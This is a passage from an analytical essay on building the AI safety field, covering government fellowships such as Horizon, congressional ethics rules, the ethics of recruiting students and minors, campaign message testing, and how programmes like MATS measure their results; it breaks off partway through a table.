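Government AI institutes hire technical staff directly. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. In 2024 Paul Christiano, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference, became head of AI safety at the American institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. These posts raise fewer questions about legitimacy because the government chooses the staff and taxpayers pay them, but a change of government can alter an institute's purpose.

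Placement programmes offer another route into government and policy work. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began in 2022, places people in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

### From application to post

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints Horizon's call for its 2027 fellows.

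| Level | Usual experience | Base salary | First term | Where they can work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months | Think tanks |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months | Congress, agencies, think tanks |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more | $190,000 or more | 12 months | Congress, agencies, think tanks |

Suppose an engineer with five years' experience applied to Horizon for a placement in Congress by the deadline of 30 August 2026. She would answer written questions, give interviews and references, and take a short paid work test. If Horizon chose her, she would probably hear by the end of November. From January to March she would train online while keeping her job, learning how the government works and how to write policy memos, and then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people. In April and May she would approach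 the offices she wanted to join, and Horizon would provide introductions and interview practice. She would start work in the summer, almost a year after applying.

Horizon would pay the fellow, and the office would direct her work. Her pay and allowances for benefits, training and moving would total up to $153,000 for the year, not counting the cost of Horizon's own staff. The office would pay nothing, which helps explain why Horizon finds places for nearly all its fellows.

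A year is a long time if the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher by about the end of the engineer's first term. Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship is a faster programme for people who already have relevant experience. It places them full-time in executive branch offices to work on AI security, starting as soon as possible, according to Opportunity Desk. The application deadline was 22 July 2026. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, allows a non-profit to pay the salary of someone working in a federal agency. People on such assignments must obey federal conflict-of-interest law, which bars them from working on official matters that affect their own or their employer's finances.

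### Ethics rules in Congress

Members of the House normally can't accept private money or free services for their official work. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests. Offices should not give fellows duties that benefit the sponsor, even indirectly. In the manual's example, a scientist on a drug company's payroll may work for the Science Committee if she doesn't work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. The committee concedes that House rules technically can't be enforced against people who aren't House employees.

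Senate offices have to disclose more. According to a guide from the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021), a supervisor must report a fellow's outside pay when the fellowship begins, every quarter, and when it ends. Fellows who will work full-time for more than 90 days must also agree to follow the Senate's code of conduct.

Many fellows and offices have not followed these rules. POGO checked 230 Senate placements made through the American Association for the Advancement of Science between 2008 and 2018 against the Senate's files. Only 30% of the fellows had submitted both required forms, though the share was 50% among those who served in 2017–18. These placements predate Horizon, so they don't show whether Horizon's fellows follow the rules.

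The Project On Government Oversight, which also sends fellows to Congress, asked the House to adopt the Senate's disclosure rules and the Senate to put its forms online. The House's 2022 guidance on fellows still does not require such disclosure.

The rules also work better for a drug company than for Horizon, which sells nothing and takes no policy positions, so hardly any AI bill would benefit it directly. It is harder to say whether a fellow should work on a bill that Horizon's donors want. POGO found that fellowship programmes did not have to disclose their funding sources.

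### Politico's investigation and the replies

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) drew public attention to Horizon, which had used money from Open Philanthropy to place more than a dozen AI fellows across Washington. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing that companies need a licence to develop advanced AI, also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI.

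Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said in Politico that the network's focus on human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought the distraction mattered especially because Congress might make only one serious attempt at AI law.

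Critics also charged that licensing would protect the leading companies from smaller competitors, and that Open Philanthropy had close ties to those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the study of earlier fields, sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton, of POGO, called the fellows' work a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of who was behind them.

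Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. He said government should have permanent technical staff, and hoped that fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the funder had played no active role in selecting, training or placing fellows. He argued that strict rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Most of the congressional offices that answered said that senior staff supervised the fellows or that members of Congress made the decisions.

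The denial of any preference about candidates is not entirely convincing. Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document which said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said applicants didn't need to hold any particular worldview. Politico showed that the fellows had access but didn't show that they had changed a bill. The licensing plan Politico described in most detail came from Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who said he had shown it to about 40 congressional staff. OpenAI's chief executive had called for licensing, while an Anthropic co-founder publicly opposed it.

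Skaggs's demand for disclosure holds up best, because it doesn't depend on showing that any fellow did something wrong. Zwetsloot did not tell Politico what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy. Tax filings, summarised in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, now give part of the answer. They show $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024, of which 39% came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife. Another 46% came through two organisations that manage charitable accounts for other donors, so the public can't tell whose money it was.

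Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund fellows. Horizon has given TechCongress $240,000 and the Association $150,000, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. These grants may help the wider profession, but they make the programmes less independent of one another.

The Washington Examiner's later investigation, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, focused on limits on selling advanced chips to China. It found that one Horizon fellow had supported such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another had researched them at the agency that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks had also hosted a fellow before introducing the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips.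 His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Horizon again replied that host offices direct the work. Someone who knew the fellows told the newspaper that the fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats.

### What the fellows have achieved

Most fellows seem to stay in policy. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated assessment by the donor adviser Founders Pledge, found that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy, though it was too early to judge the effect on their careers. Horizon wrote in its 2026 call that over 90% of alumni had moved into full-time policy and government roles.

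Even the lower figure is high, but people who apply for a policy fellowship already want policy jobs, and Horizon chooses the applicants most likely to get them. Nobody has published what happened to applicants who narrowly missed a place. If three quarters of them also went into policy, the fellowship would have raised the share of fellows entering policy by about 15 percentage points, though it might also have helped people get better jobs sooner.

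The effect on laws is even harder to trace. One fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes AI research provisions, and the committee later hired the fellow full-time. But many people shape a bill, staff usually keep their advice private, and members take the public credit. An office may also choose a fellow because it already wants to work on AI. A funder could learn a little by asking host offices what they would have done without the fellow, though grateful hosts will tend to overstate the fellow's contribution.

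Politico's headline probably overstated the network's power. By the following spring, the chair and co-chair of the House AI task force both doubted the case for strict rules on advanced AI, as Politico reported in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* (2024). The chair, Jay Obernolte, reached his position after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. This shows that well-placed staff can't secure a policy when lawmakers hear a strong case against it, but not that the fellows had no influence, since most bills fail whoever supports them.

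### Why some strategists want a new plan

Anton Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025) that the approach that had worked two years earlier was obsolete. In 2023 politicians knew they didn't understand AI and welcomed experts, who explained the technology and its dangers together. Leicht credits this approach with persuading the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to set up the first AI safety institute and hold the Bletchley summit. By 2025 politicians thought they understood AI, and their aides could quickly find out which side an expert had taken in earlier fights such as the one over SB 1047.

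Leicht thought safety advocates had no good substitute for that early access. Voters told pollsters they favoured safety rules but didn't rank them among their priorities. Republicans associated the rules with Joe Biden, while Democrats did little to defend them. Advocates couldn't rely on quiet agreement between the parties either, which works best for cheap measures that attract little attention. He warned against relabelling the same proposals as "AI security", because opponents would recognise them. Advocates who wanted Republican support would have to give up some of their policies. He also advised them to avoid easy state legislative wins that could later embarrass them.

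By early 2026 some safety researchers were also asking which of their governance plans had failed. A common plan in 2024 had been to gain time by having companies voluntarily promise to pause if tests showed that a model was too dangerous for their safeguards. Most companies' policies were weaker than Anthropic's, and Anthropic later loosened its own. The Trump administration had also reversed policies that these researchers valued and damaged relations with allies whose cooperation they wanted. One reader objected that relying on voluntary promises had been the plan of one group of organisations, not the whole field.

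Political change since then has both helped and hurt Leicht's case. In September 2026 Trump officials publicly attacked effective altruism, which supports his warning about reputations. The same month, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, though the poll doesn't show how many would change their vote over it. But *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (FedScoop, 2026) describes members of both parties pressing their leaders to act before a catastrophe, which is more open support than Leicht expected. Democrats will take over the majority in January, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026).

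### Whom to train

If Leicht is right about reputations, a programme that wants to influence Congress should look for people politicians already trust. An experienced Republican aide could learn the essentials of AI policy in a few months, while an AI researcher might need years to earn the same trust. Recruiting only from effective altruism would leave out most such people, since about 70% of the movement's members lean left. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a campaign that is already spending money to win Republican support for AI safeguards.

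A critical report quoted in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* accuses safety groups of hiring a few Republicans to look bipartisan while Democrats control the staff, money and agenda. Such hiring won't be enough if the new conservative staff have no say in the organisation's goals, so they should be able to change or reject a proposal. Programmes also need people from both parties, because a fellowship takes about a year to place someone and control of Congress can change every two years.

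Technical experts are a better fit for agencies and AI institutes. Disappointment with companies' voluntary promises strengthens the case for hiring them, because a government that wants binding rules needs people who can test a model and tell whether a company has complied. Their skills remain useful after a change of government, but only if the new government keeps the institute open and the staff are willing to stay.

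The value of generalists is harder to judge. Someone who can mainly offer a clear introduction to AI is less useful than in 2023, when few people in government could provide one. Generalists who can draft a bill, negotiate a budget or run an agency programme are still useful, but most of them already work in government. Offering them short courses and advice while they stay in their jobs may therefore achieve more than giving a recent graduate a year-long fellowship.

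The choice of country matters too. Leicht doubts that laws outside the main AI powers can do much to change how the leading companies build AI, but some of the researchers who reviewed the field's plans in early 2026 thought other governments might gain more influence. A programme like Talos depends partly on the second view being right, since its graduates can do most if European officials can get American companies to change their models, or at least disclose how they test them.

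## Persuading people fairly

Field-builders try to influence which careers people choose, and many of the people they approach are young and unsure of their plans. Teachers, parents and company recruiters also try to influence career choices. It can be hard to tell when such advice becomes manipulation, and critics say that some AI safety and effective altruism groups have been manipulative.

Philosophers have described manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, as trickery, and as pressure that falls short of coercion. In Robert Noggle's version of the trickery account, a manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulator considers faulty. Under this definition, a builder who frightens a pensioner about an imaginary hole in her roof is manipulating her. The awkward consequence for AI safety is that an organiser who honestly thinks AI may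 soon kill everyone isn't manipulating a student when he tries to make the student equally frightened.

Sincere organisers can still put too much pressure on people. Joseph Raz argued that autonomy requires a good range of options as well as freedom from coercion and manipulation. A student whose friends, rent and summer job all depend on agreeing with the organiser has few options, even if he is honest. Four questions cover both dangers.

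| Question | What an organiser can do |
|---|---|
| Does the person know who is paying and what they hope for? | Name the funder, and the career change it hopes for, before offering anything of value |
| Has the person heard the best counterarguments? | Invite an informed critic, and ask members what would change their minds |
| Can the person say no without losing friends or income? | Pay agreed stipends in full, and keep inviting people who choose other careers |
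| Would the organiser be content for the method to become public? | Let members read the group's recruitment plans |

The question about publicity adapts Immanuel Kant's principle that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it could succeed only in secret. It is also the easiest question to apply, because an organiser can imagine a student reading the notes he keeps about her.

Organisers can also ask participants how they felt. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked 1,800 people in Britain whether a campaign's approach threatened their freedom to choose, tried to make a decision for them or tried to pressure them. On a scale from 1 to 7, answers averaged 3.8 across the three questions and 4.3 on the one about pressure. A student group could put the same questions in an anonymous survey and send it to people who have stopped coming. Scores higher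 than the political campaign's would be a reason for concern.

### Recruiting at Stanford

The best-known outside criticism of student groups is a Washington Post article by Nitasha Tiku, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). It follows Gabriel Mukobi, who announced a Stanford AI alignment group in a 2022 blog post. He planned to recruit a broad group of students and "funnel" the most promising ones onwards. Because some people considered the field disreputable, he also planned to avoid approaching AI professors who did not share the group's outlook.

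That September Mukobi emailed Stanford's student mailing lists about a seminar for course credit. He wrote that AI could bring a world without disease or poverty, or cause human extinction, and he offered free bubble tea to anyone who came to the introduction. He did not mention effective altruism, though he had joined Stanford's effective altruism club before starting the group.

Mukobi was more open than the article's tone suggests. He had published his plan, and he stated the most alarming claim plainly in his email. People can study AI safety without being effective altruists, so a short invitation does not need to explain the movement. Avoiding sceptical professors is harder to defend, because they could have told students what was wrong with the arguments. Students could still hear objections from Paul Edwards, who taught a Stanford class on human extinction and thought an AI takeover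 was impossible for the next 20 or 30 years.

Tiku also reported that Open Philanthropy's fellowship paid undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their groups' expenses. An Open Philanthropy employee replied in the forum discussion *Washington Post article about EA university groups* that only someone who took a year off to organise full-time in an expensive city might get $80,000. Less than 5% of the nearly half a billion dollars that Tiku mentioned had gone to student activities. One typical group spent about $7,500, mostly on food and an annual retreat.

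This reply corrects the impression of lavish spending on every campus, but it leaves open whether newcomers knew that a foundation might be paying the friendly student who invited them. *The Importance of Building EA Communities at Universities*, a slide presentation for would-be organisers, notes that the consulting firm McKinsey spends about $1 million per campus per year. That is a fair defence of spending money on recruitment. But unlike a McKinsey recruiter, who introduces himself as one, a paid student organiser can look like any other club member.

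Dave Banerjee, a former student organiser, thought it strange to pay students to run a club when most clubs rely on volunteers. He said the money hadn't made him take the role more seriously, and proposed paying only students who needed it. Another organiser replied that serious clubs at their university, including environmental and Christian ones, also paid their leaders, and that a stipend had at least doubled the time they spent on their group. The Pathfinder Fellowship, which has since replaced most of this funding, partly addresses Banerjee's complaint by offering personal stipends to graduate students.

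Critics also object that recruiters concentrate on elite universities. This leaves out able people elsewhere, but choosing an audience isn't manipulative in itself. The slides' reason for approaching students, that they are "not locked in", is more troubling. It could mean that students lose less by changing direction, which is a considerate reason to talk to them early, but it could also mean that they are easier to sway.

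### Free travel, praise and friendship

Aric Floyd, who presents videos for 80,000 Hours, told Bergal that he found the amount spent on each attendee at Icecone, the 2022 workshop in Berkeley, "kind of absurd". He took the spending as a costly signal (one that is believable because it would be expensive to fake) that "it is actually worth it for you specifically to think about this stuff". He left convinced that he should do something about AI risk with his life.

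Floyd's reading was partly reasonable. The spending was evidence that serious people worried about AI and thought he might help. But he could not learn from it whether AI was dangerous, which he needed to know before changing his career. It was also weaker evidence than it felt, because a workshop that seems extravagant to a student may be a small expense for a billionaire's foundation. Organisers have innocent reasons to pay for travel, since otherwise only richer students could come. An organiser who spent money to make guests feel chosen would probably not want them to know that was the reason.

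Praise works similarly. Floyd said an early call with William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, made him think he might have something valuable to offer, because otherwise MacAskill wouldn't be paying attention to him. Specific praise can help a capable student who underrates herself. But even MATS struggles to rank its strongest applicants, so nobody can honestly tell a 19-year-old that she is one of the few people who could save the world.

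Praise and pressure have more effect in private conversations, because nobody else is there to disagree. A script can help if it reminds the organiser to ask about the student's own plans and mention other careers. If the script leads to the same application form whatever the student says, the organiser should tell the student that the conversation is a sales pitch.

Friendship may be the hardest influence to handle, because it can sway people without anyone doing anything wrong. Adam Kaufman, the Redwood researcher, made most of his close friends through Harvard's AI safety group. Samuel Ratnam, an alignment researcher, lives in an "AI safety group house", according to 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), a feature about young effective altruists. Someone whose job, home and friends all depend on AI safety could lose them all at once if they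 came to doubt the work. Organisers can encourage members to keep friends outside the group, and can stay in touch with people who leave.

### From charity to AI

Many people first heard about AI risk from a group that seemed to be about charity. 34th Street Magazine describes a 2026 meeting of the effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania. The club's president, Hazem Hassan, began by comparing a guide dog, which costs $40,000 to train, with an operation that treats an eye disease in Africa for less than $20. The movement now puts more effort into preventing an AI catastrophe than into any other cause, and Hassan was considering a career in AI safety.

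The guide dog example supports working on AI safety only if a student also accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe and that she can do something about it. Some versions of the argument also give great weight to people who don't yet exist. Brian Berkey, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who has long supported effective altruism, thinks such risks deserve attention but puts improving existing lives ahead of creating new ones. A fair organiser would say at the first meeting that much of the movement works on AI, and let members hear why someone like Berkey disagrees.

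Banerjee worried that his group spent little time on cause prioritisation (comparing problems to decide which most deserve effort). The organiser who disagreed with him about pay thought that most undergraduates couldn't do this rigorously. Someone else replied that every student can at least work out where her values differ from those of 80,000 Hours. That seems a reasonable minimum, because a student who hasn't done it is choosing a career largely on trust.

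This problem has become less common. Bergal says that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, but now people more often encounter it directly.

### Urgency

One reader of Bergal's argument for capacity-building had met dozens of people in public health and similar fields who seemed to be under pressure to work on AI regardless of their skills. Another reader replied that this was an emergency and that a lot of people should drop what they were doing. If the forecasts of late 2026 are roughly right, the second reader has a point, and an organiser who hid the urgency would mislead people.

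An organiser usually chooses how long a student gets to decide. If a recruit has 1.5 years of useful work ahead, a week to think takes up little more than 1% of that time. That is a small loss compared with training someone who leaves after two months. It is therefore a bad sign if an organiser refuses a week's delay, unless a job or grant has a real deadline.

Fear can also harm the people who feel it. Hassan says many people in effective altruism have mental health problems, and compares believing in AI doom to learning that the whole world has cancer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed "doomers" for a petrol bomb attack on the home of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. An online account in the alleged attacker's name had discussed a book that predicts human extinction. This doesn't show that the book caused the attack, and OpenAI benefits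 when its critics look dangerous. Still, organisers who tell people that the world may end should notice who is struggling and help them find support, even if they will never work on AI.

### Programmes for minors

Teenagers have less experience of being recruited, depend on adults for money and approval, and can't easily leave a residential programme far from home. The Atlas Fellowship took participants aged 13 to 19. In 2022 it chose 100 of more than 4,000 applicants and offered scholarships of up to $50,000, paid for by Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund.

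Evan Osgood attended the fellowship before his last year of school. It flew him from Ohio to Berkeley for 12 days of games and classes, and a presentation by alignment researchers convinced him that AI was a serious threat. He also learned that the world had only about 100 AI safety researchers, roughly a third of McAleese's count for 2022. Osgood seems glad he went. He now does research on AI security and helps a charity for Ukrainian refugees.

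Ratnam had a worse experience at Non-Trivial, a programme for high school students with scholarships of $2,000 to $10,000. He said its worksheets felt as though they "indoctrinate you into an ideology". He later returned as a facilitator and tried to win others over to AI safety.

A former Atlas participant, whom 34th Street Magazine calls Alice, said an instructor took her aside during the party on the last night to challenge her feminism. He set a timer and told her she could go back to the party when it rang. By then she was crying, but she stayed to argue. She later limited her contact with effective altruists. This is one person's account, and the magazine doesn't give the instructor's side. If it is accurate, the timer did little to make the conversation voluntary, because he was on the staff and she was a student far from home.

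The best defence of these programmes is that able teenagers enjoy hard ideas and adult company, and summer camps for mathematics or religion offer much the same. That justifies teaching them about AI, but not steering them towards a career, especially with a scholarship larger than many families' yearly income. Organisers who work with minors should show parents the syllabus, include speakers who disagree, ban private late-night talks with staff, and make clear that a scholarship doesn't depend on a student's opinions or plans. Funders also have little to gain from recruiting school pupils if AI timelines are as short as they looked in late 2026.

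### How pressure harms the field

Pressure can also bring the wrong people into a field. Hawking (2022), in *Bad omens in current community building*, argued that student groups were trying to engage as many newcomers as possible with methods that undermined careful thinking. He invoked Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people target it. He thought these methods drove away many of the people effective altruism most needed.

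A group that treats doubts as obstacles will plausibly lose some of the students who want to check the arguments for themselves and keep those who readily trust confident people. The group could then grow while its membership became more deferential, and nobody would notice because the organiser counts only those who remain. This would be particularly damaging in AI safety, where the scarce skill is judgement about which problems matter.

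Organisers can leave too. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the effective altruism club at the University of Toronto, received grant money and mentors from the Centre for Effective Altruism. She found the mentors keen to make converts, and thought it was hard to introduce the ideas without telling students which careers to choose. She liked the ideas but quit because she "didn't enjoy how instrumental" she felt.

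Nobody has measured how many people leave for such reasons. Coefficient Giving's career survey can't show it, because its respondents were already doing this kind of work or seemed likely to. Bergal acknowledges that recruitment can misrepresent ideas and put off people who might have been sympathetic, but thinks the benefits have been much larger. She may be right overall, but organisers could keep most of those benefits while dropping the methods that drive people away.

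### Effective messages and accurate ones

Campaigners who want public support for AI rules have begun to test which messages work. *How to mobilize people on AI risk* is a Manifund funding proposal from Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements. The lab planned to show people different harms from AI and measure whether they would sign a petition or join a campaign. The campaigning essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes the resulting trial, which the lab registered in advance and ran with 3,467 British adults in 2026. The lab scored each harm on an index of people's willingness to act.

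| Harm from AI | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The scores compare the messages with one another and don't show what share of readers each one persuaded. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure combines the groups. If the trial kept the eight groups in the lab's plan, each had about 430 people. With groups that size, a difference of less than about six percentage points in signing rates between two groups could easily be due to chance.

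*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a test with 1,063 respondents, also found extinction the weakest theme, but in this test the strongest themes were jobs and children. The finding about extinction is therefore more reliable than the ranking of the other harms. Neither result is much evidence about how to recruit researchers, who make a much larger commitment than someone signing a petition. Politicians may also respond differently. The campaign group ControlAI talked about extinction and persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly.

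A campaigner could conclude from the trial that she should talk about data centres' use of water and electricity. That is fair if she thinks the harm is serious and tells people what else she wants. If she thinks the harm is trivial and uses it to collect names for a campaign about superintelligence, she is trying to give people a worry she considers mistaken, which is manipulation on Noggle's account. Supporters who found out would also have good reason to withdraw.

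People can change their beliefs about extinction quickly, even if the subject rarely moves them to act. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew least about the subject changed their minds most. The researchers think the audience was responding to new information. The result suggests that organisers can persuade people while letting them hear both sides.

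It doesn't show that 70% is a better estimate than 50%. 34th Street Magazine cites a group of sceptical forecasters with good records who gave a 7.6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. They were answering a different question, but in their view a speaker who moved an audience from 50% to 70% would probably have made its estimate less accurate.

Even a careful figure can change as people repeat it. The forecasters counted either the death of more than half of humanity or a severe fall in average happiness as a catastrophe. Hassan compared their forecast to a guessing game with a one in 13 chance that half of everybody dies, which leaves out the fall in happiness and makes the forecast sound deadlier than it was. He probably didn't mean to mislead anyone. Organisers can prevent such mistakes by having someone who knows the evidence check each message before testing, and testing only the versions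 that person considers true.

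## Measuring whether a programme worked

A funder deciding whether to renew a grant needs to know how many people changed course because of the programme and how good their work is. Organisers can count alumni with safety jobs, and experts can read what the alumni write. But nobody can observe what those alumni would have done without the programme.

Suppose 80 of a fellowship's 100 alumni now have safety jobs. If 60 of them would have found such jobs anyway, the fellowship added 20 careers. It might also have brought the other 60 into the field six months sooner. If each recruit has 1.5 years of useful work ahead, the 20 extra careers add 30 years of work, and the 60 earlier starts add another 30. Simply counting jobs would attribute all 80 careers to the fellowship and leave out the time gained from earlier starts.

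Even the 20 careers may overstate the gain. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026) points out that a placement adds to the field only if the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. She suggests asking hiring managers who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied.

Research quality is harder to define. Ryan Kidd of MATS notes that people in the field still disagree about whether training models on human ratings, the standard way to make chatbots helpful, has been good for safety. An evaluator can ask experts to score research without telling them who attended a fellowship, but the scores will still depend on what the experts think is important.

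### Kinds of evidence

The table runs from the weakest evidence of a programme's effect to the strongest.

| Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction scores | People can enjoy a programme that changes nothing |
| Testimonials | Organisers choose the best stories |
| Share of alumni in safety jobs | Many would have found such jobs anyway |
| Alumni's own estimates of the programme's influence | They have to guess what they would have done otherwise |
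| Surveys before and after | People change over a year without any programme |
| Comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place | Those admitted may have been slightly better |
| Random assignment | It needs many participants, and some drop out of the study |

Thomas-Walters, a professional evaluator who is new to AI safety, audited what 17 talent programmes had published. None had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. BlueDot reports that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define these roles or explain how it counted them. About 14% of BlueDot's former students have full-time safety jobs, according to 80,000 Hours' figures, so BlueDot is probably counting other jobs too.

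Participants' ratings are the weakest kind of evidence that a programme worked, and Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship, is unusually frank about their limits. Its fellows rate the programme 8.8 out of 10, but it warns applicants that such scores are easy to game and aren't the same as research impact.

In response to the audit, Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed evaluations of MATS but never published them. These may be better than any published evaluation, since the funder's staff know the research well, but other donors can't check them and other programmes can't learn from them. Kidd also thought that AI Safety Camp had paid for an outside evaluation because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to commission one. If so, funders could get more evaluations by making them a condition of large grants.

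### Coefficient Giving's survey of careers

The largest published survey of what brings people into the field comes from Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team. In 2023 the team surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included staff at AI companies and policy organisations as well as people early in their careers. It asked them to name the four most important influences on their current path, without giving them a list to choose from.

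| Influence | People who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Sixty percent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. Asya Bergal, who published the results, gives several reasons to distrust them. The team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do field-building. Respondents also knew the funder was asking, which may have made them think of its grantees. Bergal says the team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data.

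How the team found respondents could greatly affect the results. In an extreme case, if 60 respondents came through university groups and all of them named one, only 22 of the other 269 (8%) would have done so. Coefficient Giving hasn't published how many respondents came from each source, so outsiders can't tell how far the real sample was from this case.

The answers also mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS had barely begun, so its 2% doesn't indicate how important it is now. Because the team surveyed people who had already entered the field or seemed likely to, the results can't show what share of a student group's members go on to safety work. The survey is reasonable evidence that student groups, career advice and conferences reached many of the people who later did this work, but much weaker evidence of how many would otherwise have done something else.

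### What MATS alumni report

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS adds these together to get 78%.

The response rate implies that about 157 people could have replied. About 56 said they were doing alignment work, and about 85 didn't reply. The true share would be 36% if none of those 85 were doing alignment work and 90% if all of them were. It is probably well inside that range, but narrowing it further would require assumptions about the people who didn't reply.

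MATS also asked whether alumni would have produced their publications without the programme. It reports that 78% of respondents said "possibly" or "probably" not, but it combines the two answers, so readers can't tell how many were fairly confident. Only 24% said MATS had sped up a publication by at least a month. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong. Thirty percent of alumni would have come without any stipend, and Thomas-Walters thinks this suggests many were motivated enough to enter the field anyway. It could also mean they valued the mentors highly, so it isn't strong evidence against the programme.

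Some individual cases are more persuasive. Marius Hobbhahn developed his research agenda at MATS and found early colleagues there. He says that Apollo Research, the testing organisation he then founded, would not exist without MATS. He describes how the programme helped, which makes his claim more credible than a survey answer. Still, he had already tried to interest academics in AI safety and paused a doctorate to work on it, so he might have founded something similar later.

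Later figures look better, but MATS gives less detail about them. In a 2025 call for applications, MATS said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. In its call for summer 2026, it gave a figure of about 80% for alumni in general. MATS didn't explain in either call who replied or what counts as safety work. After a 2024 extension for selected fellows, MATS found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. MATS could have reported either 61% or 83% for the same people, depending on whether it counted the second group.

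MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, 106 of which it could analyse by cohort. In every cohort, at least 83% said they worked at an AI safety organisation. But MATS warns that more successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply, so it treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 60% of alumni work in AI safety, and 40% of them answer the survey, compared with 10% of the rest. For every 100 alumni, 24 people in the field and 4 outside it would reply, so 86% of respondents would work in AI safety. The overall response rate would be 28%, close to the rate for MATS, which received 123 replies from the roughly 450 people it had trained.

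The 2025 results have other problems. One cohort had only four respondents, so its 100% employment rate means very little. In another, all 18 respondents were reported to work at a leading AI company and 94% at an AI safety organisation, which suggests that the analysis misclassified employers. The written summary also ranks connections and a stronger CV above research skills as benefits of MATS, but the table shows 32 mentions for skills, 30 for the CV and 24 for connections.

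### Turning careers into research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building organisation, commissioned models to compare programmes as different as a summer school and a prize. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability, working at peak productivity on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them).

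The modellers calculated a participant's total over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

| Factor | What it measures | Value used |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist-equivalence | Value of a role compared with a research scientist | 10 for a professor, 0.1 for a doctoral student |
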